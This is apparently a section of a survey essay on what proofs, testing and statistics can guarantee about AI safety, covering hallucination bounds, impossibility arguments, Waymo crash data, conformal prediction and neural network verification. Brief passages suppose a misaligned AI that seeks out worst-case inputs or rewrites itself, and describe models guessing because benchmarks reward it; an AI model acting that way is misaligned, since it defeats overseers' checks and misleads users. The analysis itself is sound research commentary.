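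*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier, one that small changes rarely fool, can exist only if at least one class has much of its probability in a small volume. Photographs probably meet this condition, since a picture made of random pixels almost never looks like a cat. This doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists for photographs, but it removes the reason for thinking that geometry makes one impossible. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the geometric limit from real datasets and concluded that geometry was not the only reason existing classifiers were vulnerable. People also recognise slightly altered photographs easily, so robust classification seems possible.

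Whether adversarial examples are inevitable therefore depends on the data and on how much the attacker may change the input. For some models and inputs, developers can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer, and these proofs hold whatever the general theorems imply.

### Do language models have to make things up?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked one for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. Researchers disagree about whether such errors are inevitable, largely because they make different assumptions.

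Kalai and Vempala proved the best-known result in 2024. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate it for a model that learns from n true statements and then produces statements of its own. The model is calibrated if, roughly, any group of statements to which it gives the same probability is as common in its output as in the source of its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's rate of false statements, g(H), satisfies

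g(H) ≥ p(U) − Mis(g, p) − K(n + 1)/(δ|U|)

Here p(U) is the missing mass, the probability that the next statement from the source is one the training data did not contain. Mis(g, p) measures how far the model is from being calibrated, K is the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of plausible statements absent from the training data. The last term is small if falsehoods vastly outnumber truths and the training set is not too large. A calibrated model must leave some probability for facts it has not seen, but it cannot distinguish them from falsehoods, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

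Developers can estimate the missing mass with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, by measuring the share of the training data made up of items that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their version subtracts the model's miscalibration and two corrections, which for birthdays are 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the corrections total about one percentage point, which leaves a bound of 19%. With 10,000 examples, they exceed 90 points, so the bound falls below zero and gives no information about the error rate.

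Das and Srivastava asked whether a model could avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they prove that an innovating model almost certainly produces some falsehoods. At most K statements are true, and they assume that each of the |U| unseen plausible statements is equally likely to be one of them. The chance that a given unseen statement is true is then at most K/|U|, which is one in a million if there are a million truths and a trillion unseen statements. More training data would not help as long as the model keeps innovating.

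The argument depends mostly on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add should assign a higher probability to the correct answer to a sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment in which the assumption probably fails. They trained very simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, and the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that a human and four language models rejected. But the judges were asked whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, and the models were far weaker than a modern chatbot. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without ending innovation.

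Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to imitate text but have had no further training. A system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would be easy to build and would never hallucinate. The bound would not apply to it because it is not calibrated. In their view, hallucinations persist in finished products partly because of how developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong one would lose nine. If a model is 80% sure, answering would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1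 point on average, so it would do better to abstain.

Abstaining prevents false statements but not necessarily failures. If a company sells a chatbot to answer tax questions and the chatbot declines an ordinary one, the company has not delivered its service. Xu makes a similar point about a model that has learned that doubling a number means adding it to itself. Nobody wants that model to answer "I don't know" when asked for twice one. How much usefulness a developer has to give up depends on how well the model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot.

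Even this ability requires memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) considers a model that only has to recognise the facts in its training data and may treat everything else as false. The data contain no errors, but the facts follow no pattern and are very rare among plausible claims. A model that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of the false claims then needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. This is 6.6 bits if it accepts 1% of false claims and 20 bits if it accepts one in a million. A billion facts at 20 bits each require about 2.5 gigabytes, and the requirement keeps growing as ε approaches zero.

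Guo and Li show that a model with too little memory minimises its usual training penalty by assigning some falsehoods as much confidence as facts. They found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones trained further on book ID numbers. This limit applies to what the model itself stores, so a product that looks up facts in a database can avoid it.

Another argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a version of it to show that its significance is limited. One such proof numbers all possible language models and all possible inputs, and for input number i, accepts only answers that none of the first i models gives. Model number k is then wrong on input k and every later input, so every model is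 wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof is valid, but it defines correct answers by excluding the ones the models give.

Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that half of all queries are the first input on a list, a quarter are the second, an eighth are the third, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 inputs and wrong on all the others errs about once in a million queries. They prove that a developer can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired with enough correct training data from the same distribution as the queries. The method in their proof memorises answers, so it needs an enormous amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible inputs of length 20. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about language.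 The result therefore rebuts a proof that hallucination is inevitable, but it does not give developers a practical way to build a product.

Xu objects that the queries will not keep coming from the same distribution, a possibility that Suzuki and colleagues deliberately leave out of their analysis. Even a tiny error rate also produces many errors over enough queries, and Suzuki and colleagues accept that whether this matters can depend on the application.

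### Sweeping claims of impossibility

Some recent papers go much further and claim to prove that no useful AI system can be safe. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) argues that any network able to approximate every continuous function is full of "catastrophes". In the most common networks, these are the places where the slope of the output changes abruptly. A network with 100 neurons and two inputs would be catastrophically unstable over more than 40% of its input space. The paper also calculates that a safe network could have at most 0.000028 neurons or parameters.

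By that standard a single neuron is unsafe, which suggests that the definition is wrong, because a change of slope isn't a harm. For example, an insulin pump might use a network that computes a dose x. Most such networks are built from the operation R(x), which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If the maker adds a last step that outputs R(x) − R(x − 10), the pump can never deliver more than 10 units. This step adds two changes of slope, which the definition counts as "catastrophes", but it makes the network safer.

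Yao also appeals to a theorem by Hassler Whitney, and reads it as showing that almost every smooth function is densely filled with singularities. But in the classic case of smooth maps from one plane to another, Whitney found that the typical singularities lie along curves and at isolated points, which do not fill the plane. Also, a particular trained network may not compute a dangerous function even if its type of network can represent one, just as a calculator program is not a virus merely because people can write viruses in the same programming language.

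Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, offers five further arguments. One is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so a random search would never find one. The proof sketch shows at most that the boundary between safe and unsafe systems is infinitely thin. Safe systems could still make up a measurable share of the total, just as a country has area although its border has none. In the paper's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas the expected number would be zero if safe systems had measure zero.

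Another of the five arguments assumes that only one behaviour counts as safe. A system with two yes-or-no inputs has 16 possible behaviours, so only one in 16 would be safe, and the fraction shrinks extremely fast as inputs are added. But most safety requirements forbid a few things and permit the rest. If the system is only forbidden to answer yes when both inputs are yes, 8 of the 16 behaviours are safe. The fraction stays at one half with any number of inputs, provided the requirement forbids one answer for a single combination of inputs.

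Yao's argument about verification is sounder. Checking whether a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient on every instance of the problem. This is also true of conventional circuits and programs, but engineers verify many of them because the instances they meet are often easier than the worst ones. Yao replies that only the worst cases matter with advanced AI, since a capable system with the wrong goals would seek them out. That is a good reason to check a system on its worst inputs, but it doesn't show that the system is among the hardest to check. Developers also have some control over how hard a system is to check.

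Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers records of an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which measures how much information the record contains. Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, no sound proof system can establish for any record that it both complies with the policy and has a complexity above n. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity.

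The conclusion does not follow. The theorem concerns a statement that combines compliance with a claim about complexity, and the complexity claim is the part that resists proof, as Gregory Chaitin's work in the 1970s had already shown. A verifier only has to prove compliance. Suppose the policy is that a car must not choose a speed above 100 km/h. The record may include hours of enormously complex video, but a verifier can ignore the video, read the chosen speed and compare it with 100. It will certify every compliant record without proving how complex any of them is.

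### Undecidability and the single system

The most serious impossibility arguments rest on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, we can turn any program Q into a new one that first runs Q and then, if Q finishes, does something forbidden. The new program is safe only if Q runs for ever. A checker that judged every program correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

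AI systems are programs, and Rice's theorem implies that no checker can correctly judge the safety of all of them. A particular system may still be provably safe. Each checker fails on some program, but another checker may handle that program, and the first may handle the one that a maker wants to sell. For example, anyone can prove that a program which prints "hello" and stops will never print a password, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever print one.

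Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build systems from parts and operations with proven properties, rather than try to prove things about an arbitrary system afterwards. A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so in principle one could check it on every input. In practice this is infeasible for all but tiny inputs, because even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 8 bits per pixel has 2^6272 possible versions.

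Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter, in which a second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output of the combined system has passed the judge. However, the default may be useless to the user, and somebody has to write the judge, which is easy when it enforces a maximum dose of insulin but very hard when it has to recognise good advice. Agents, which call a model repeatedly in a loop, may also never finish, so Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps.

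Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a single fixed, finite system can be verified, though this may take impossibly long. The paper deals mainly with systems that rewrite themselves, and proves that no algorithm can tell, for all such systems, whether a property that holds now will survive the next modification. A supervising AI does not help, because one able to check a fully general system would be just as hard to verify.

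This result also covers all systems at once, but a maker can choose a more restricted system. For example, the maker could let a system install a new version of itself only with a proof that the new version meets the specification. This rule would block some safe modifications. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, but a buyer of a braking system loses little if the checker rejects a few safe designs, provided it never approves an unsafe one.

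The theorems do rule out a checker that would give regulators the right verdict on every system. Developers therefore have to design systems that can be checked, and training for accuracy alone does not ensure that they can be.

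## What testing can guarantee

The most direct way to check a system is to use it many times and count how often it fails. Testers don't need to understand how the system works, which makes the method attractive for large neural networks. The number of tests mainly determines how low an upper limit testers can put on the failure rate.

### The arithmetic of clean tests

The 3/n rule of thumb follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n tests without a failure, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The values that remain satisfy

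(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≥ ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is roughly

p ≤ 3/n

If people use a chatbot a million times a day, the 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean tests still allows 1,000 failures a day. A tester needs 3 million clean tests to show that the chatbot fails at most once a day on average, and about 58 million to show that it has a 95% chance of getting through a day without a failure.

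Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than showing a lower failure rate. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, whereas a limit ten times lower always takes ten times as many tests. The tests are still useful after a failure. If the tester fixed the number of tests in advance, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

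The 95% is the minimum chance that testing will catch a system that fails more than once in 1,000 uses, not the probability that a system that passes is good. Suppose 1,000 developers each submit a system that fails slightly more often than that. About 50 of them will pass 3,000 tests by luck, and all 50 certificates will be wrong. So how much a buyer should trust a certificate depends partly on what else is known about the systems developers submit.

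*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to software that estimates customers' ages at self-service tills. Selling a restricted product to a child breaks the law, while checking an adult's identity card only takes time, so the test allows no mistakes on customers under 18. The tester sets a threshold just above the software's highest age estimate for any child in the test, and everyone with a lower estimate has to show identification. In a simulation with 1,500 children, enough to support 99.8% reliability at 95% confidence, the threshold was 25.1 years, and 23% of adults between 18 and 50 would have had to show identification.

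The researchers acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make the reliability look better than it is. Their formula also assumes that all children are equally likely to get through, which is false even in their own simulation. The simulated estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of three years, so about one 17-year-old in 290 would pass as an adult, compared with one 12-year-old in 160,000. The failure rate over all ages from 12 to 17 is about 0.09%, well within the 0.2% that the test supports, but for 17-year-olds alone it is 0.35%.

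### Failure rates too low to test for

Testing works well for moderately demanding targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a backup protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, which is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. By the formula above, showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. The real system rarely has to act, but engineers can simulate one demand after another.

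This method is far too slow to verify aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached the same conclusion that year.

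A Bayesian version of the argument shows how little a long run without failures proves. If a tester has no other evidence and considers all failure rates equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of surviving another 10,000. After ten years of continuous operation without a failure, the chance of one in the next hour is still about one in 88,000, more than 10,000 times the aviation limit.

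Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not solve this problem. Two systems that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 would fail together only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were unrelated. But separately written programs may fail on the same inputs, and nobody can confirm by experiment that they don't at such low rates. Confidence in these rates therefore has to rest largely on evidence other than testing, such as knowledge of the design. This does not imply that aircraft are unsafe.

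### Driverless miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same arithmetic to cars in 2016. They used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as their standard, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses it too. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

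Waymo has since driven almost exactly this far. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer. Over the whole distance, this comes to about 180 such crashes, compared with the 1,020 expected at the human rate. The reduction is larger for crashes that caused a serious injury or death, with about 3 instead of the expected 58. All these figures include crashes regardless of fault.

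This is strong evidence on injuries, because with 180 crashes, chance can't explain a gap of this size. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study run by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and not by Waymo, found much the same, with 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Individual crash reports are also consistent with this result. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo car from behind, and the reviewers found only a handful in which the Waymo car's own driving may have contributed.

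The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not list them separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison, but public records contain at least two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars. NBC Bay Area described a multi-car collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, its car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian. Understanding AI recounts that a motorcyclist hit the car from behind and was thrown into the path of another car. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) also mentions a fatal collision, which may be one of these two or a third.

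At the human rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had a 43% chance of two fatal crashes or fewer. With two, the 95% limit is 6.3 divided by 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate. Waymo would need about 580 million miles with no further deaths to pass Kalra and Paddock's test. (The comparison is rough, since the human figure counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, covers the whole country and includes freeways.)

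Serious injuries provide indirect evidence about deaths. If about the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, 95% fewer serious crashes should also mean far fewer deaths. But the share could differ, because a driving system might avoid nearly all ordinary crashes and still make a rare mistake, such as misjudging a crowd, that kills several people at once. Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than the average human driver, but the miles driven so far do not establish this.

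The size of Waymo's advantage also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in an area, including drunk and exhausted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. If leaving out impaired drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. The company also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about three quarters. These choices don't account for all of Waymo's advantage over the average driver, but whether beating that driver is good enough is a separate question about acceptable risk.

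The choice of which crashes to count matters more for individual cities. IIHS counted all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, and by this measure Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. In Waymo's count of injury crashes, San Francisco had the largest reduction of the five areas, at 90%.

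The record is also less informative about new roads. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so it could not have revealed the trouble with closed freeway lanes. Quartz reports that analysts have also pointed to the cars' reliance on roads mapped in advance. In Atlanta, the newest area in the data, the cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

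Software updates raise a similar problem, because the 271.3 million miles combine many versions. Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 17 million miles a month. If a version stays in service for one month and nobody dies, its own miles support an upper limit of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate. The older miles are still relevant if the new version drives much like its predecessors, but that is a judgement about the software that the mileage cannot confirm.

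### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble real use, for cars and for any other system. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, stress that reliability depends on what users do with a system. A tester needs the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose an image classifier fails on 0.01% of daytime pictures and 1% of night-time pictures. If only 1% of the test pictures show night scenes, the classifier has a 55% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and the tester will then report an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. If 30% of the pictures in use show night scenes, the true failure rate is 0.3%.

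A tester who wants to improve a product deliberately picks the inputs most likely to break it. This may reveal many failures that are useful to the developers, but the share of those inputs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in use. Dong and colleagues found only two earlier studies that explicitly took the operational profile into account when testing machine learning components. Their own method divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often the model fails in each, and weights the results by how often each region occurs in use.

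The tests must also be independent. Salako and Zhao give the example of a self-driving car that meets a sudden change in conditions and makes a series of mistakes. Successes cluster in the same way. A tester's 3,000 pictures might be 100 frames from each of 30 short videos. If the frames in each video are so alike that the system gets all or none of them right, the tester has effectively run only 30 tests, and the limit is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

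If developers change a system after testing it, the evidence strictly applies only to the old version. Testers of nuclear protection software follow this rule, so when a test reveals a failure, engineers fix the fault and the testers start again from zero. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining, so it is hard to check a claim that the change was small.

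Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. A wrong diagnosis, for example, may be discovered years later or never. If testers notice only half of the failures, n tests with no observed failures support an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate, instead of 3/n. If they don't know what share they miss, the tests support no limit.

Even for cars, whether an event counts as a failure depends on the rules used. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. Understanding AI reports that an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The Waymo car's mistake clearly contributed to the crash, but the company's comparison with human drivers excludes it because nothing touched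 the Waymo car. The company has a good reason for this rule, since police data on human drivers also leave out untouched vehicles.

### When more testing adds no confidence

Assessors are seldom certain that all these assumptions hold. Bayesian statistics lets them include their doubts in the calculation. They start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates based on earlier evidence, and update it with the test results. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only a few beliefs that they can defend, then calculate the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

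Suppose an assessor has to show that a protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands (b), and is 75% sure before testing (θ) that it fails at most once in 100,000 (ε). The least favourable prior puts the 75% exactly at ε and the other 25% just above b. If the tests are independent, the lowest confidence after n clean tests is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

This is 88% after 10,000 tests and 98% after 30,000, and it approaches certainty as the tests continue.

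Salako and Zhao add doubt about independence. In their model, x is the probability of a failure and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean tests is

(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − x however many tests are run. A system that just misses the target of one in 10,000 would then pass any number of tests with a probability of 99.99%. The table shows the results for the example if the assessor assigns a 5% probability to successes and failures clustering to an unknown degree.

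| Clean tests | Lowest confidence, independence certain | Lowest confidence, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A million successes leave the assessor with less confidence than none because a faulty test becomes a better explanation as the run of successes grows. Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 demands would very probably have failed at least once by then, whereas a test that produces only easy inputs or overlooks failures would still be reporting success. These figures are also the lowest compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs, so someone with good reason to expect an even lower failure rate could justifiably remain more confident.

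The result is different if the system might be perfect, because a perfect system also passes every test. Salako and Zhao consider a simple nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% sure contains no faults. With a 5% doubt about independence, confidence that the system meets the target rises towards 93% but no further. If the doubt is 30% or more, confidence stays at 70% however many tests it passes. Salako and Zhao do not think self-driving software can be free of faults, so its assessors cannot rely on this possibility.

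Small doubts about whether tests are independent can also greatly weaken what they guarantee. In another example, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are assumed to be independent, the 99% upper limit on its failure rate is about one in 21,000. A 0.35% doubt about that assumption raises the limit to one in ten.

A few failures can help, because they show that the tests can detect failures and that the results aren't all copies of the first. Confidence can then approach certainty again, although each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. But if the failures are isolated, and the assessor's belief in clustering is at least as strong as the belief that the system meets its design goal, the lowest justifiable confidence is zero however long testing continues. It then makes more sense to examine the tests than to run more of them, for example by feeding in cases known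 to cause failures and checking whether the procedure catches them.

### Conformal prediction

Developers can let a system give several answers and guarantee how often the right one is among them, instead of limiting how often a single answer is wrong. The usual method is conformal prediction, which can be added to almost any trained model. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include it among the confidence measures in their templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe.

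Suppose a hospital has a model that assigns probabilities to possible diagnoses, and it wants lists that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It takes 19 past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The hospital sorts the scores and uses the 18th smallest as its threshold. If that score is 0.8, each later patient's list consists of the diagnoses with a probability of at least 20%. A patient with 55% for pneumonia, 30% for bronchitis, 10% for asthma and 5% for cancer gets a list containing pneumonia and bronchitis.

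The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the next patient comes from the same source as the 19, that patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. (This assumes that no two scores are equal.) In 18 of the 20 places it does not exceed the threshold, which means that the right diagnosis is on the list. The probability is therefore 18/20, or 90%. With n past patients and a permitted error rate α, the hospital uses the score whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

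P(right answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate. However, a poor model produces longer lists, and a useless one may list nearly every disease, which doesn't help a doctor. The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble past ones, so distribution shift can break it, just as it breaks the 3/n rule.

The 90% is an average over the different sets of past patients the hospital might have drawn. An unlucky draw gives a threshold that is too strict, which leaves the right diagnosis off too many lists. With 19 past patients, there is about an 8% chance that fewer than 80% of later lists will contain the right diagnosis. With 999, the share of lists that contain it will usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

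The guarantee is also an average over future patients. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 patients have common conditions, and their lists contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time. The other 100 have a rare condition, and their lists contain the right diagnosis 45% of the time. Overall, 855 + 45 = 900 lists contain the right diagnosis, which is the promised 90%, even though the method fails more than half of the patients with the rare condition.

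The hospital can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each group. It then needs enough past patients from every group and must know which group a new patient belongs to. With a rare disease, that may be what the doctor is trying to find out. The hospital cannot set a threshold for each individual patient, because it has no set of past cases exactly like that patient. Statisticians have proved that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee 90% for every possible patient unless its lists are too long to be useful.

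## What mathematical proof can guarantee

Testing covers only the inputs someone has tried, whereas a proof can cover every input in a defined set. For example, a network receives a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If each number may move by one step up or down, the photograph has up to 3^3072 versions, more than 10^1,465. A proof can cover all of them with one calculation about the whole set.

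For a network f, an input x₀ and a permitted change ε, the claim usually has this form:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x) satisfies P

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and P is a property of the output, such as the network giving x the same label as x₀. The set of inputs can also be defined by a range for each number, rather than by closeness to one example. The ACAS Xu networks take only five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so engineers can describe a whole kind of situation this way. One standard property is that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within the stated ranges.

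### How to bound an output

The simplest method is to calculate with intervals instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with one input,

f(x) = R(2x − 1) − R(x − 1)

where R again replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and an engineer wants to prove that f(x) is always at least 0.75. The first term, R(2x − 1), lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The second, R(x − 1), lies between 0 and 0.1. Their difference therefore lies between 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. The lower limit is below 0.75, so the proof fails.

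The claim is nevertheless true, because f(x) actually ranges from 0.8 to 1.1. The interval method loses precision because it treats the two terms as unrelated. To reach 0.7, x would have to be 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second. Approximate methods like this never prove a false claim if the tool works correctly, but they can fail to prove a true one.

A better approximation uses a bound that depends on x. Over this range, R(x − 1) is at most 0.5x − 0.45, the straight line joining its end points. So f(x) is at least (2x − 1) − (0.5x − 0.45) = 1.5x − 0.55, which is never below 0.8, and this proves the claim.

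An exact method splits the problem into cases instead. If x is at most 1, the second term is 0 and f(x) = 2x − 1, which runs from 0.8 to 1. If x is above 1, f(x) = x, which runs up to 1.1. Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Practical tools use approximate bounds to dismiss most cases at once and split only the rest.

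Verifying a neural network is decidable because the network is finite, but it may take too long to be practical. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such networks can encode logic puzzles that require a list of conditions to be true at the same time, so verifying a network is, in the worst case, at least as hard as solving these puzzles.

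### What the tools can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen tools on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track by proving the property or finding an input that violated it. The table gives its results on four kinds of network.

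| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the ACAS Xu questions originally took days to answer, but the competing tools had less than two minutes for each. The traffic sign networks show that a verifier is also useful when it finds no proof. Two of the three networks label more than 95% of German test signs correctly, yet in 36 of 45 cases the winning tool found a change within the permitted range that altered the label.

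The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, so most neurons probably cannot switch on or off. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The designers of the transformer benchmark also made it harder by removing the pictures that a simple method could settle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This is weak evidence that it proved them all, because a reported proof is accepted unless another tool finds a counterexample, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

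Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such result, and an unfinished tool gave 955. Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to a limit can fall on the wrong side of it. The organisers hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

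### Certified robustness

Researchers summarise such proofs as a network's certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report results on a standard set of small photographs for networks trained to make proofs easier. With changes of up to 2 steps out of 255, one network labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these pictures correctly, so developers currently have to accept lower accuracy to get certificates.

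A certificate covers small changes to one picture, but not fog, a new camera angle or the next photograph. Another benchmark in the competition uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes. The winner proved 93 of 100 claims, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A developer could run a verifier on each new picture, but it would show only that the label is stable. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness means it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version.

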